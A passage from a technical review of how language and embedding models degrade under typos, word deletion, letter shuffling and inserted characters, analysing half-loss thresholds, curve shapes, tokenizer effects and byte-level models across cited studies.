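A half-loss level would tell readers everything about a normalised corruption curve if all models' curves had the same shape and differed only in how far they stretched along the corruption axis. Performance relative to clean text would then be

S(r) = g(r/r50),

where r50 is a model's half-loss level and g is a function that all models share. Anyone who knew g could redraw a model's curve from r50 alone. If the shapes differ, as they did for the gradual and abrupt models, r50 is not enough.

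If all models followed the same curve, they would have the same half-loss level, which would describe the corruption and the task but couldn't be used to rank the models. A single threshold works best when the models' curves have the same shape but are stretched by different amounts.

### Embedding models under word and character damage

Tao and colleagues looked for a common curve in nine embedding models and 18 decoder-only language models. Embedding models turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, predict the next token from the text so far. The researchers corrupted the input at 13 rates between 0 and 50%, mainly by deleting words or replacing characters with random ones.

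The main task for the embedding models was to rate how similar two sentences are. The score is the rank correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings, so 1 means the same order and unrelated ratings score about 0. Because chance is zero, half of the clean score is also halfway to chance. Tao and colleagues divided each model's scores by its clean score and fitted

S(r) = A × exp(−k × r) + (1 − A).

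The decay rate k sets how fast performance falls. The amplitude A is the share of performance that corruption can remove, so the curve approaches a floor of 1 − A. When A is 1, the curve falls towards zero, and each extra point of corruption removes the same share of the remaining performance.

All nine embedding models had an amplitude of about 1. To find where such a curve loses half of its clean value, set S(r) to 0.5. Then A × exp(−k × r) = A − 0.5, and taking logarithms gives

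r50 = (1/k) × ln(A/(A − 0.5)).

With A = 1 this is ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k. The third row of the table applies it to the fitted decay rates.

| Nine embedding models | Word deletion | Character replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate k | 1.41 to 1.57 | 5.68 to 8.70 |
| Spread between curves | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Half-loss level from the formula | 44% to 49% | 8% to 12% |
| Measured score kept at a rate of 10% | 87% to 89% | 51% to 63% |

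The spread is the standard deviation across models as a percentage of their mean, averaged over all the non-zero corruption rates.

Character replacement does more harm than word deletion at any given rate, and the models differ more under it even when the harm is about the same. Deleting 30% of the words leaves the models with between 63% and 65% of their clean scores. Replacing 10% of the characters does about as much harm, but the models' scores range over 12 points instead of 2. Tao and colleagues attribute most of the difference to tokenizers, since one wrong character can change how a whole word splits into tokens. The same contrast appeared when the models searched for scientific documents, with a spread of 2.2% for word deletion and 17.1% for character replacement.

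Tao and colleagues call a response universal when models share the same decay rate, so they count word deletion as universal but not character replacement. The half-loss level is a more useful summary under character replacement, where it differs between models by a factor of about 1.5. Under word deletion, all nine models lose half of their score at about the same point, so the half-loss level barely separates them. If the curves are exponentials with an amplitude of 1, each model's whole curve can also be calculated from its half-loss level.

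The exponential is only approximately right, however. At a character rate of 10%, the fitted curves predict that models keep between 42% and 57% of the clean score, several points below the measured values. The formula puts seven of the nine half-loss levels below 10%, when all nine are above it according to the measured scores. Interpolating between measured scores would avoid this error.

### What the stretching exponent means

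Tao and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula, the stretched exponential. With an amplitude of 1, it is

S(r) = exp(−(k × r)^β),

which is the Weibull function from the section on measurement. With β = 1 it becomes the plain exponential. They estimated β at 0.958 for character replacement, with a 95% interval from 0.899 to 1.017, and at 1.181 for word deletion, with an interval from 1.028 to 1.334.

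They take the second value to mean that the first few deleted words do disproportionate damage, but the formula implies the opposite. When k × r is below 1, raising it to a power above 1 makes it smaller, so the early loss is smaller than under a plain exponential with the same k. The early loss is also smaller if both curves lose half of performance at a deletion rate of 46%. Deleting the first 5% of words then reduces performance by 7.3% under the plain exponential, but by only 4.9% with β = 1.181. Later deletions remove a growing share of the remaining performance, perhaps because the surviving words provide less and less context.

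The measured scores fit this corrected reading. At a word rate of 10%, the models kept 87% to 89% of their clean score, slightly more than the 85% to 87% that their plain exponentials give. The evidence that β exceeds 1 is also weaker than Tao and colleagues report. They give a p-value below 0.0001, but an interval with a lower end of 1.028 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02.

### Training models onto a common curve

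To investigate why the nine finished models resembled one another, Tao and colleagues tested eight text encoders, including BERT and the encoder half of T5, whose original training did not teach them to compare sentences. Under word deletion, the encoders' decay rates ranged from 2.1 to 9.7.

The researchers then used 50,000 sentence pairs to give all eight the same contrastive training, which pulls the representations of matching sentences together and pushes the others apart. Afterwards, their decay rates were between 1.41 and 1.57, the same range as for the nine finished models.

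| Spread between the eight encoders | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | 14.3% | 2.8% |
| Character replacement | 29.7% | 13.0% |

This is good evidence that training can produce a common curve, because the comparison follows the same eight models and averages over ten random versions of the damage at each rate. Tao and colleagues attribute the common curve to the training objective rather than the architecture. But the eight encoders also learned from the same sentence pairs, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. Some of the early scatter may come from dividing by low clean scores, since the untrained encoders had not learned the task.

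E5-Mistral, an embedding model with 7 billion parameters, complicates their conclusion. They group it with the models trained without the sentence-level objective and report that it does not follow the common curve, but their list of models gives its training as contrastive. If the list is right, contrastive training was not enough to make this model follow the curve.

### Language models and the agreement measure

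For the 18 language models, Tao and colleagues did not measure whether answers were right. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and they compared these probabilities for clean and damaged versions of 1,000 sentences. Their measure of difference was the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS). If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average,

JS = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M),

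where KL(P, M) is the average of ln(P/M) over all tokens, weighted by P. The divergence is 0 when the two sets are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, when they have no token in common. The plotted curve is 1 − JS, the retained agreement.

By this measure, the language models' curves had a spread of 2.0% under word deletion and 4.8% under character replacement. The models ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and came from nine families, so the similarity extends well beyond one developer's models. But the curves measure retained agreement, which can behave very differently from accuracy.

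Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%, and typos change these to 60% and 40%. The retained agreement falls to 0.94, although the right answer still has the higher probability. If the probabilities instead start at 52% and 48% and typos swap them, the wrong answer becomes more likely, but the retained agreement stays above 0.999. A model that gives the same wrong answer with and without typos has perfect agreement.

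Corruption can affect a model's accuracy and its probabilities differently. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models from two families on French text with light and heavy changes. Under heavy changes, larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but the errors in their probabilities grew at least as much. One model, Gemma-3-27B, lost less accuracy with heavy keyboard typos than with light ones, although the probability it gave to correct answers worsened.

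The agreement measure also makes models look more alike than some other scales would, because it can't fall below about 0.31. At a character rate of 10%, the 18 models' divergences ranged from 0.24 to 0.36. Their standard deviation was about 13% of the average divergence but only about 5% of the average retained agreement. When Tao and colleagues divided each model's divergence by its own maximum level, the spreads became 5.7% for word deletion and 7.0% for character replacement. The models were still more alike under word deletion, but most of the difference between the two types of corruption had disappeared.

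### Why the amplitude matters for a threshold

The language models' fitted amplitudes (A) ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. The logarithm in the half-loss formula is ln(0.53/0.03), or 2.87, when A = 0.53, and ln 3, or 1.10, when A = 0.75, so two models with the same decay rate could have half-loss levels that differ by a factor of 2.6. If A is 0.5 or less, the curve levels off at or above half of the clean value, and the model never loses half of its performance.

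Tao and colleagues remove the amplitude before they compare the language models' decay rates. The rates then vary by 5.3% under word deletion and 15.2% under character replacement. Removing the amplitude makes sense for testing whether models share a decay rate. But the half-loss level depends on both the amplitude and the decay rate, so a shared decay rate would not be enough to recover the curve from the threshold.

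The two numbers are also hard to estimate separately. The table shows two constructed curves, one with A = 0.53 and k = 2.5, the other with A = 0.75 and k = 1.5.

| Corruption rate | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.53, k = 2.5 | 88.3% | 79.1% | 72.0% | 66.5% | 62.2% |
| A = 0.75, k = 1.5 | 89.6% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 66.2% | 60.4% |

The two curves never differ by more than 2 points up to a rate of 50%, so a small measurement error could make either formula fit better. But the first has a half-loss level of 115%, which is impossible, while the second has one of 73%. A trade-off like this may explain why the real curves lie within about 2% of each other under word deletion even though their fitted amplitudes differ so much. If a curve hasn't reached the halfway mark within the tested range, it is safer to report a censored threshold than to extend the formula.

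Caution is needed in interpreting the fitted floors, because an amplitude of 0.75 implies that retained agreement eventually falls to 0.25, which is below the measure's minimum possible value.

### Predicting a curve from clean performance

If models share a curve, a researcher could predict how much a new model's score would drop without testing it on corrupted text. This looks realistic for embedding models under word deletion. A new model that scores 0.85 on clean text would probably score about 0.54 with 30% of the words deleted, if it belongs to the same group as the nine models.

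Tao and colleagues found evidence that language models follow the same curve shape. They averaged the character-replacement curves of all models but one, used the average to predict the remaining model's divergence, and repeated this for each model in turn. The predictions had an error of 3.5%. Clean performance did not contribute to them, because retained agreement is 1 on clean text for every model.

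The 3.5% prediction error also follows from the spread that Tao and colleagues had already reported. If models are normally distributed around their mean with a standard deviation of 4.8%, their average distance from the mean is about 0.8 × 4.8%, or 3.8%. The error is therefore another measure of how close together the agreement curves are. Tao and colleagues warn that the prediction "is not a promise about top-1 accuracy", meaning the accuracy of the model's preferred answer.

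Accuracy results are less encouraging. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on identifying what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but with typos it lost nearly nine times as many points as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 1.3. Among the other models with reasonable clean accuracy, losses ranged from 6.9 to 26 points.

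The ratio of nine is unreliable because 1.3 points is only six or seven of the 500 requests, and the test used one random version of the typos. Losses vary much too widely across models for clean accuracy to predict them. Swapping neighbouring words had a small and more consistent effect, averaging 2.2 points. That fits the finding that models differ more under character damage, although small losses also leave less room for models to differ.

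### Accuracy curves with different shapes

Tao and colleagues report some accuracy curves from an experiment on whether training with damaged text helps. The curves below are for the comparison models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained only on clean text. One task is to sort news stories into four topics, and the other is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative.

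| Characters replaced | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, smaller model | 67% | 68% | 67% | 63% | 62% | 46% |
| News topics, larger model | 76% | 78% | 76% | 78% | 76% | 61% |
| Film reviews, smaller model | 90% | 85% | 79% | 81% | 71% | 57% |
| Film reviews, larger model | 91% | 88% | 83% | 77% | 71% | 55% |

On news topics, accuracy stays nearly flat at first and then falls. The larger model loses no accuracy up to a corruption rate of 20% but has lost 15 points by 30%. On film reviews, both models lose accuracy almost from the start. Chance is 25% for news topics and 50% for film reviews, so the accuracy halfway to chance differs between the tasks. On reviews, the two models fall halfway to chance at rates of 20.7% and 20.3%. On news topics, the smaller model reaches that point at 30% and the larger model at a rate above 30%.

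In these results, the task affects the curve more than the model does. Both models belong to the same family, though, so they may be unusually alike.

Comparing curves at the same fraction of their half-loss levels is a simple way to check whether they share a shape. An exponential that falls towards chance keeps 71% of its above-chance accuracy at half of its half-loss level. At about that point, the smaller model kept 73% on reviews and 90% on news topics, and the larger model kept 80% on reviews. At a corruption rate of 30%, the models kept only 18% and 12% on reviews, while exponentials with the same half-loss levels would keep about 36%. The models' accuracy fell more slowly than an exponential at first and then faster.

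The small network that Garg and Beck trained on number sequences shows the same pattern. An exponential with the same half-loss level, about 38%, would fall to 83% at a corruption rate of 10% and to 40% at 50%, but the network scored 94.9% and 22.6%. The GSM8K curve for Qwen3-30B, quoted at the start, has a different shape, staying close to an exponential up to a typo strength of 50 and then dropping below it.

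Zhao and colleagues found larger differences between tasks in their multilingual typo tests. When the Qwen models judged whether one sentence follows from another, a typo rate of 10% left their performance almost unchanged. On school-level arithmetic problems, their accuracy fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%. That is still about two-thirds of their clean accuracy, so the test doesn't show the curve's shape around the point where half of accuracy is lost.

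### Sigmoids from noise inside the network

Some studies, like Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, add random noise to a model's internal activations (hidden states) and leave the text intact. These studies don't directly measure the effects of typos or deleted words, but they show what shapes an accuracy curve can take.

Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, increased such noise from zero to 50 times the size of the hidden state in five open models. Accuracy changed little at low noise (at a noise level of 0.2, it was still within 2–5% of its original value), then dropped steeply and levelled off near random guessing. A sigmoid fitted every model well, with an R² of at least 0.94. They suggest that the pattern reflects a "phase transition", in which noise beyond a critical level overwhelms the signal.

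A good sigmoid fit is weak evidence for a critical level, because a sigmoid can also closely fit a curve that has none. For example, an exponential in which accuracy halves with each unit of noise has no critical level. It keeps 93% of the original accuracy at a noise level of 0.1, 81% at 0.3, 50% at 1, 12.5% at 3 and 0.1% at 10. The sigmoid 1/(1 + x^1.4), where x is the noise level, fits those five values with an R² of 0.99. When noise is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the exponential also looks flat, then steep, then flat again.

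The good fits also don't show that the five models share one curve, because fitting each model separately allows each its own midpoint and slope. If the slopes differ, the midpoint alone doesn't determine a model's curve. The place where noise was added also varied. Jerge and Evans normally used the last layer, but they used the first for gpt-oss-20B because the standard set-up made its output unusable.

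*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) reports different curve shapes for two models with the same architecture, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. One model wrote out its reasoning as text, while the other used latent reasoning, passing hidden states from step to step. On GSM8K, the text-reasoning model's accuracy stayed flat under light noise and then fell sharply, while the latent-reasoning model's accuracy declined from the start.

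Zou and colleagues attribute the difference between written and latent reasoning to whether small errors carry over from one step to the next. Written reasoning turns each step into tokens, so noise too weak to change a token disappears. In latent reasoning, the same noise passes into the next step and can grow.

However, the noise entered the two models at different points. In the model with written reasoning, it entered just before each token was chosen, so it could affect later steps only by changing that token. In the latent model, it entered the hidden state at each of six reasoning steps. This difference may explain part of the difference in curve shape. The experiment also used one random seed and only 330 test problems from GSM8K.

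The paper gives a formula for the flat-then-falling shape. Let Δ be the gap between the model's scores for the best token and the runner-up, σ the strength of the noise, and C a constant for how strongly the noise affects that gap. The share of clean accuracy that remains is

S(σ) = Φ(Δ/(√C × σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. When the noise in the gap, √C × σ, is half as large as Δ, the model keeps 97.7% of its accuracy. When the two are equal, it keeps 84%.

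As noise grows, Δ/(√C × σ) approaches zero and S approaches one half from above, so by this formula a model would never lose half of its clean accuracy. This is because the derivation includes only two candidate tokens, and a model guessing between them would still be right half the time. On GSM8K, which has many possible answers, accuracy can fall almost to zero.

The formula also uses the same gap for every question, although some answers win by much more than others. Widely varying gaps would make the curve fall gradually even when the model writes out its reasoning, just as widely varying breaking levels would.

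## Whether one corruption scale is fair to different model families

Even if every model's curve had the same shape, ranking models by half-loss level would be fair only if a given corruption rate were equivalent for each model, and often it isn't. A typo rate measures the share of letters changed, but most models process text as tokens, and the same typos can change many tokens in one model's input and fewer in another's. The ranking may then partly reflect how the models split text.

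### From letters to words

The mismatch begins before any model reads the text, because a given letter error rate produces a higher word error rate. If each letter independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has no errors with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, so 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error.

| Share of letters damaged | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
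| Share of five-letter words hit | 10% | 23% | 41% | 67% | 83% | 97% |

A study that compares typos in 10% of characters with deletion of 10% of words is comparing light damage to about four words in ten with the complete loss of one in ten. A typo rate of about 2% would affect only a tenth of five-letter words.

It also matters whether typos are spread out or bunched together. The GSM8K curve for Qwen3-30B, quoted at the start, comes from *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, by Zhuo, Ning and colleagues. Their typo strength is the percentage of English words longer than two letters that receive typos, and each chosen word gets four. The question about the last train to Leeds has nine such words, so a strength of 30 puts about 11 typos into two or three of them, or roughly 25 typos per 100 letters in the whole question. The same number of typos placed at random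 would hit about three-quarters of all five-letter words, whereas bunching them badly damages a few words and leaves most intact.

### How a tokenizer amplifies a typo

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary. It usually gives a common word its own token and splits rarer words into pieces. "Sunday" is probably a single token, but "Sundsy" probably isn't in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer might split it into "S", "und" and "sy". The model then receives three tokens that may have nothing to do with days of the week. Another tokenizer might split the same typo differently, or not at all. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite* that a tokenizer built from web text is more likely to have a token for "teh" than one built from carefully edited text.

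Tao and colleagues measured this effect with the token-edit distance. This is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the clean token sequence into the damaged one, divided by the length of the clean sequence. The table shows this distance at a corruption rate of 10%.

| Tokenizer | Words deleted | Characters replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
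| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| Llama | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

The ratio falls towards four at higher corruption rates, so they report that character noise changes the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as word deletion does. They attribute this difference to re-splitting, but much of it comes from the number of words affected. At a rate of 10%, random typos affect about four times as many words as deletion does, which leaves a factor of about two for re-splitting. At 50%, typos affect only about twice as many words, which fits the fall in the ratio.

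Re-splitting may also explain why models differ more under typos than under deleted words. Tao and colleagues kept the share of damaged characters fixed but grouped the damage into longer and longer blocks. As the blocks grew from one character to 12, the token-edit distance fell from 0.73 to 0.36, and the spread between the nine embedding models' curves from 14.3% to 5.6%. But longer blocks also damage fewer words, so this experiment doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

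The spread was also smaller among models that share a tokenizer, at 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another, compared with 14.2% for all nine models. But models that share a tokenizer often also have similar architectures and training.

Token edits don't fully measure the harm either. When Tao and colleagues compared word and character edits with the same token-edit distance, a word edit still changed a model's representation of the sentence about three times as much. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that the harm from the same token edits can also differ between models. It compares two small models that use the GPT-2 tokenizer, so a typo adds the same number of tokens for both. One model builds each token's representation from the bytes that spell it (an English letter takes one byte). Across 110 pairs of clean and misspelt prompts, typos changed that model's predictions less than the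 other model's.

### Three kinds of damage on one test

Zhuo and colleagues' results show how much a ranking can depend on the kind of damage. Their paper first appeared in October 2025, and an early version tested only inserted characters, mainly invisible ones meant to stop people from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. The February 2026 version added typos and shuffled letters. The conference version, *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (2026), describes all three kinds.

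The half-loss levels below are the corruption levels at which accuracy falls to half its clean value, estimated by linear interpolation from the GSM8K scores in the February 2026 version. For typos and shuffled letters, the scale is the percentage of words longer than two letters that the procedure damages. For insertions, it is the number of invisible characters added after each visible one.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Typos | Shuffled letters | Inserted characters |
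|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 30 | 58 | below 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 31 | 82 | below 1 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 95.6% | 42 | 88 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 44 | not reached | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 35 | not reached | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 46 | 85 | below 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 56 | not reached | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 68 | not reached | above 3 |

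"Not reached" means that the model kept more than half of its clean accuracy even with all of the longer words shuffled. The shuffling rate can't go any higher, so these models have no half-loss level for shuffling. DeepSeek-Reasoner's half-loss level for insertions is only censored, because the model still scored 70.6% with three inserted characters, and more could be inserted.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B without reasoning score within a point of each other on clean text. Llama holds up clearly better against typos, but when an invisible character follows each visible one, Llama scores 10.0% and Qwen scores 43.4%. With shuffled letters, their half-loss levels are only three points apart, which is too close to separate them. GSM8K's test set has about 1,300 problems, so accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Because Qwen's accuracy falls so slowly under shuffling, that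 becomes an error of about four points in its half-loss level.

Larger models generally do better. Among the Qwen3 models, the half-loss level for typos rises from about 21 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 44 for the 32-billion one. But Qwen3-235B does worse than Qwen3-32B with typos, though it does better with the other two kinds of damage. With one inserted character, the 14-billion-parameter model also scores lower than the 8-billion one, at 11.7% compared with 18.8%.

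Reasoning before answering raises the half-loss level for typos by about 10 to 18 points in the three models tested with and without it. But under the heaviest shuffling, it lowers Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 71.6% to 58.0% and raises DeepSeek's from 82.6% to 90.4%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

### Why equal strengths do unequal harm

Typos and shuffling share a scale in this table, but typos do far more harm at each strength. Four edits can destroy a short word such as "half", which an arithmetic problem may depend on. The substitutions can also turn letters into digits, such as "a" into "4" and "e" into "3", which could add stray numbers to the problem. So typos at high strengths probably don't always preserve the correct answer.

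Shuffling keeps every letter, so a reader can often work out the word. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, put the letters of every word in the British National Corpus into alphabetical order and found that only about 1.3% of the distinct words became identical to another.

That figure understates the risk of shuffling, because those words include very common ones such as "how" and "who". Multiplying their number by their average frequency gives about 36 million occurrences, roughly a third of the corpus. Context usually makes clear which word is meant. The older model BERT preferred the right one 97% of the time, though it saw the rest of the sentence unshuffled.

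The harm from inserted characters depends on which characters they are. In the early version of their paper, Zhuo and colleagues report that Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% when they inserted the same invisible character every time, and 2.2% when they drew from 256 different ones. Inserting one capital "A" after each character reduced accuracy to 3.2%, a lower score than with two. The tokenizer often merged a single "A" with the letters around it. When they forced it to keep every character separate, one "A" no longer did more harm than two.

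Another experiment left the text intact but made every character its own token, which separated the effect of splitting text into smaller tokens from the effect of damaging it. Both versions of the paper give the same results.

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |
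| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |

The large models lose little accuracy from splitting alone. Llama-3.1-70B loses about 5 points this way, but nearly 84 when one character is inserted after each visible one. Most of the larger loss must therefore come from the inserted characters rather than from fragmented words. Small models are much more sensitive to splitting. Qwen3-0.6B loses more than half of its clean accuracy even though every letter is correct, so by the usual count it passes its half-loss level at a corruption rate of zero.

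### Models that read bytes or characters

Some models avoid re-splitting by reading text one character or one byte at a time, so a wrong letter changes only one unit of input. This doesn't guarantee robustness. According to Tao and colleagues, Belinkov and Bisk found in 2018 that typos and scrambled words severely damaged the output of translation systems that read characters.

Belinkov and Bisk also tried representing each word by the average of its letters, a method that Sperduti and Moreo describe. An average ignores order, so shuffling a word's letters does not change its representation. Such a model would look perfectly robust to shuffling, but replacing a letter would still change the average.

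More recent evidence favours models that read smaller units of text in some tests. Tao and colleagues gave CANINE, which reads characters, the same contrastive training as three models that read pieces of words. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score and the others kept 49% to 55%. When words were deleted instead, all four did about equally well. We would expect this pattern if the difference arises because replaced characters change how the other models split words into pieces, although CANINE's architecture and original training differ too.

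*KOMBO* (2026) found a similar pattern in Korean, where each written character is a block of letters called jamo. It tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another, raising the typo rate from 0 to 40% in steps of five points. Models that split text into jamo or whole characters declined gradually, while those that used larger pieces were much more fragile. A "character" error rate is also ambiguous in Korean, because it can count either written characters or jamo. The word 한국 (Korea) has two characters and six jamo, so one wrong jamo is an error rate of 50% if characters are counted and 17% if jamo are.

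Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, compared byte-reading models with a standard token-reading Transformer, all trained on the same clean text with matched computing power. They tested the models on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four continuations, using five kinds of corruption: deleted characters, repeated characters, extra spacing, random capitals and all capitals. Their robustness score is the percentage of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps under corruption, with chance at 25%.

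| Model | Clean accuracy | Average damaged accuracy | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (tokens) | 54.5% | 30.9% | 20.2 |
| LlamaByte (bytes) | 40.5% | 30.7% | 36.9 |
| SpaceByte++ (bytes) | 55.7% | 36.2% | 36.4 |
| H-Net, two-stage (bytes) | 57.4% | 38.0% | 39.0 |

The Transformer and LlamaByte have almost the same accuracy on damaged text, but LlamaByte's robustness score is nearly twice as high. This is mainly because LlamaByte is much less accurate on clean text, so its accuracy drops less when the text is damaged. A user would gain no accuracy on either kind of text by choosing LlamaByte.

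SpaceByte++ is a fairer comparison because its clean accuracy is close to the Transformer's. It keeps 5.3 points more accuracy on damaged text, but about nine-tenths of that advantage comes from the two tests with changed capitals. In all capitals, SpaceByte++ scores 54.0% and the Transformer 38.9%. With deleted characters, the scores are 30.9% and 29.9%, and with extra spacing they are 31.0% and 31.1%. These results support the claim that byte-reading models handle unusual capitals better, but show little advantage on ordinary typing errors, where both models score close to chance.

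Later byte-level studies have the same difficulty. In *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), the new model averages 29.00% on clean and damaged HellaSwag questions and a Transformer averages 27.73%, both a few points above chance. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports averages of 30.5% and 30.7% for two versions of an H-Net with 680 million parameters. An H-Net of that size averaged 36.4% in Hwang and colleagues' tests, so differences in training or set-up may affect scores more than the improvements these studies report.

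Altıntaş and colleagues made the most controlled comparison of tokenizers. They trained 14 models with the same architecture, starting point and sources of training text, changing only the tokenizer. Native speakers wrote realistic variations of simple questions in five languages. With typos and similar noise in English, the models lost 10% to 19% of their clean accuracy, and the average was 15%. The byte-level model lost 14%. The most robust tokenizer overall was TokenMonster, which uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens rather than bytes and is designed to limit how many ways the same word can be split.

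The main set has only 40 questions per language, so a difference of one percentage point means little. Each model was also trained on the same number of tokens, which gave the byte-level model much less text than the others. A separate check on four models suggested that this difference affects clean accuracy more than robustness.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The simplest improvement is to report results separately for several kinds of corruption, because averaging them would hide changes in how the models rank. For example, Llama-3.1-70B appears more robust than Qwen3-30B when tested only on typos, but less robust when tested only on inserted characters.

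The task and prompt should also stay the same across model families. Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen and DeepSeek instructions in Chinese and gave Llama an English translation, so differences between the families may partly reflect the prompts. Changing the prompt can have a large effect. When they added one worked example of removing the invisible characters, Llama's accuracy with one inserted character rose from 10.0% to 50.8%, above the 43.4% that Qwen3-30B scored without an example. Qwen3-30B scored 78.8% with the example, so it still scored higher than Llama when both had equivalent prompts.

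Similar clean accuracy makes retention scores easier to compare, as LlamaByte shows, but the models can still differ in ability. If two models score 94% on an easy test, one may be close to its limit while the other could solve much harder problems, and that extra ability may help it recover corrupted questions.

Measuring the damage in token edits as well as characters is more controversial. Token edits can help explain why a model fails, but they give strange results when used to rank models. Suppose two models both lose half of their performance when 10% of characters are wrong, and one uses the Qwen2.5 tokenizer while the other uses GTR-T5's. By Tao and colleagues' measurements, that damage is 0.66 edits per token for the first model and 0.86 for the second, so the second would look 30% more robust only because its tokenizer breaks words up more. A model that reads bytes and loses half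 of its performance at the same 10% would have only about 0.10 edits per token, so it would look by far the most fragile of the three.

A more basic objection is that people make typos, not token edits. If a model fails because its tokenizer splits "Sundsy" into unhelpful pieces, the person who mistyped "Sunday" in a question about a train still gets a wrong answer. Similarly, an LD50 is based on the amount of poison an animal receives, not the amount that reaches a particular organ. On this view, a weak tokenizer is part of the model and should count against it.

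This objection is convincing when the goal is to choose a model. Rankings should give every model the same damaged text, use damage that users can produce, and report the corruption rate in letters along with the share of words affected. Counting token edits is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a different tokenizer would help, but it doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because the same number of token edits can do very different amounts of harm.

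The same reasoning applies to anything that processes the text before it reaches the model. In Altıntaş and colleagues' tests, the 14 models lost an average of 53% of their clean accuracy when the text used decorative Unicode letters, but the model with the XGLM tokenizer lost only 11%. That tokenizer converts decorative letters into ordinary ones, which removes much of the corruption. A spelling corrector could do the same for typos. If a product includes one, the test should include it too, so that the half-loss level describes the whole product.

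## Whether surviving corruption shows understanding

A model's accuracy can survive corruption for at least four reasons. The model may recover the damaged text, such as by reading "Sundsy" as "Sunday". The answer may not depend on the damaged part, as in "last train to Leeds leave on Sunday", which is still recognizable as a question about a time. The benchmark may contain accidental cues, so that a model can often answer correctly by picking the longest option. The model may also have seen the question and its answer during training and need only a fragment to recall the answer.

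A corruption curve counts right answers, so all four can produce the same curve and the same half-loss level. Separating them takes extra tests.

### Recovering scrambled words

The most direct test of recovery is to ask a model to write out the original text. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 news sentences with the letters of every word randomly scrambled. Its corrections removed about 95% of the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn a sentence back into the original.

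They also asked multiple-choice questions about the news and scrambled the sentence that contained the answer. To score the results, they used a relative of above-chance retention:

(scrambled accuracy − floor) / (clean accuracy − floor).

The floor is accuracy when random letters replace the words of the evidence. It rises above chance if the model already knows the answer, has memorised the question or can exploit a cue in the options. The ratio therefore measures how much the scrambled evidence itself helps. GPT-4 kept 87.8% with every word scrambled. The news dated from March to August 2023, so memorisation was unlikely.

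This is good evidence of recovery, but recovery may require little understanding. Sperduti and Moreo showed that very few distinct English words become identical when scrambled, so a dictionary could restore many of them. *Word Form Matters* (2025) notes that early studies of scrambled text compared only inputs and outputs, which leaves open how the models recover the words. Garg and Beck looked inside their small network and found that a few positions did most of the repair.

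### Language inference without nouns

Deleting words leaves less recoverable information than scrambling them. Research on this has mostly used natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Random guessing would therefore be right about one time in three.

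MNLI, a widely used benchmark, has 433,000 sentence pairs from ten kinds of speech and writing. In ANLI, annotators saw a premise and a label and wrote a hypothesis to mislead a strong model. They did this in three rounds, partly to avoid the accidental cues found in earlier benchmarks.

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) removed every noun from the MNLI and ANLI benchmarks. On MNLI, BERT's accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 69.8%, so it kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy. On the first round of ANLI, the related model RoBERTa fell from 73.8% to 43.7% and kept just 26%. They concluded that MNLI contained cues that remained after the nouns were removed.

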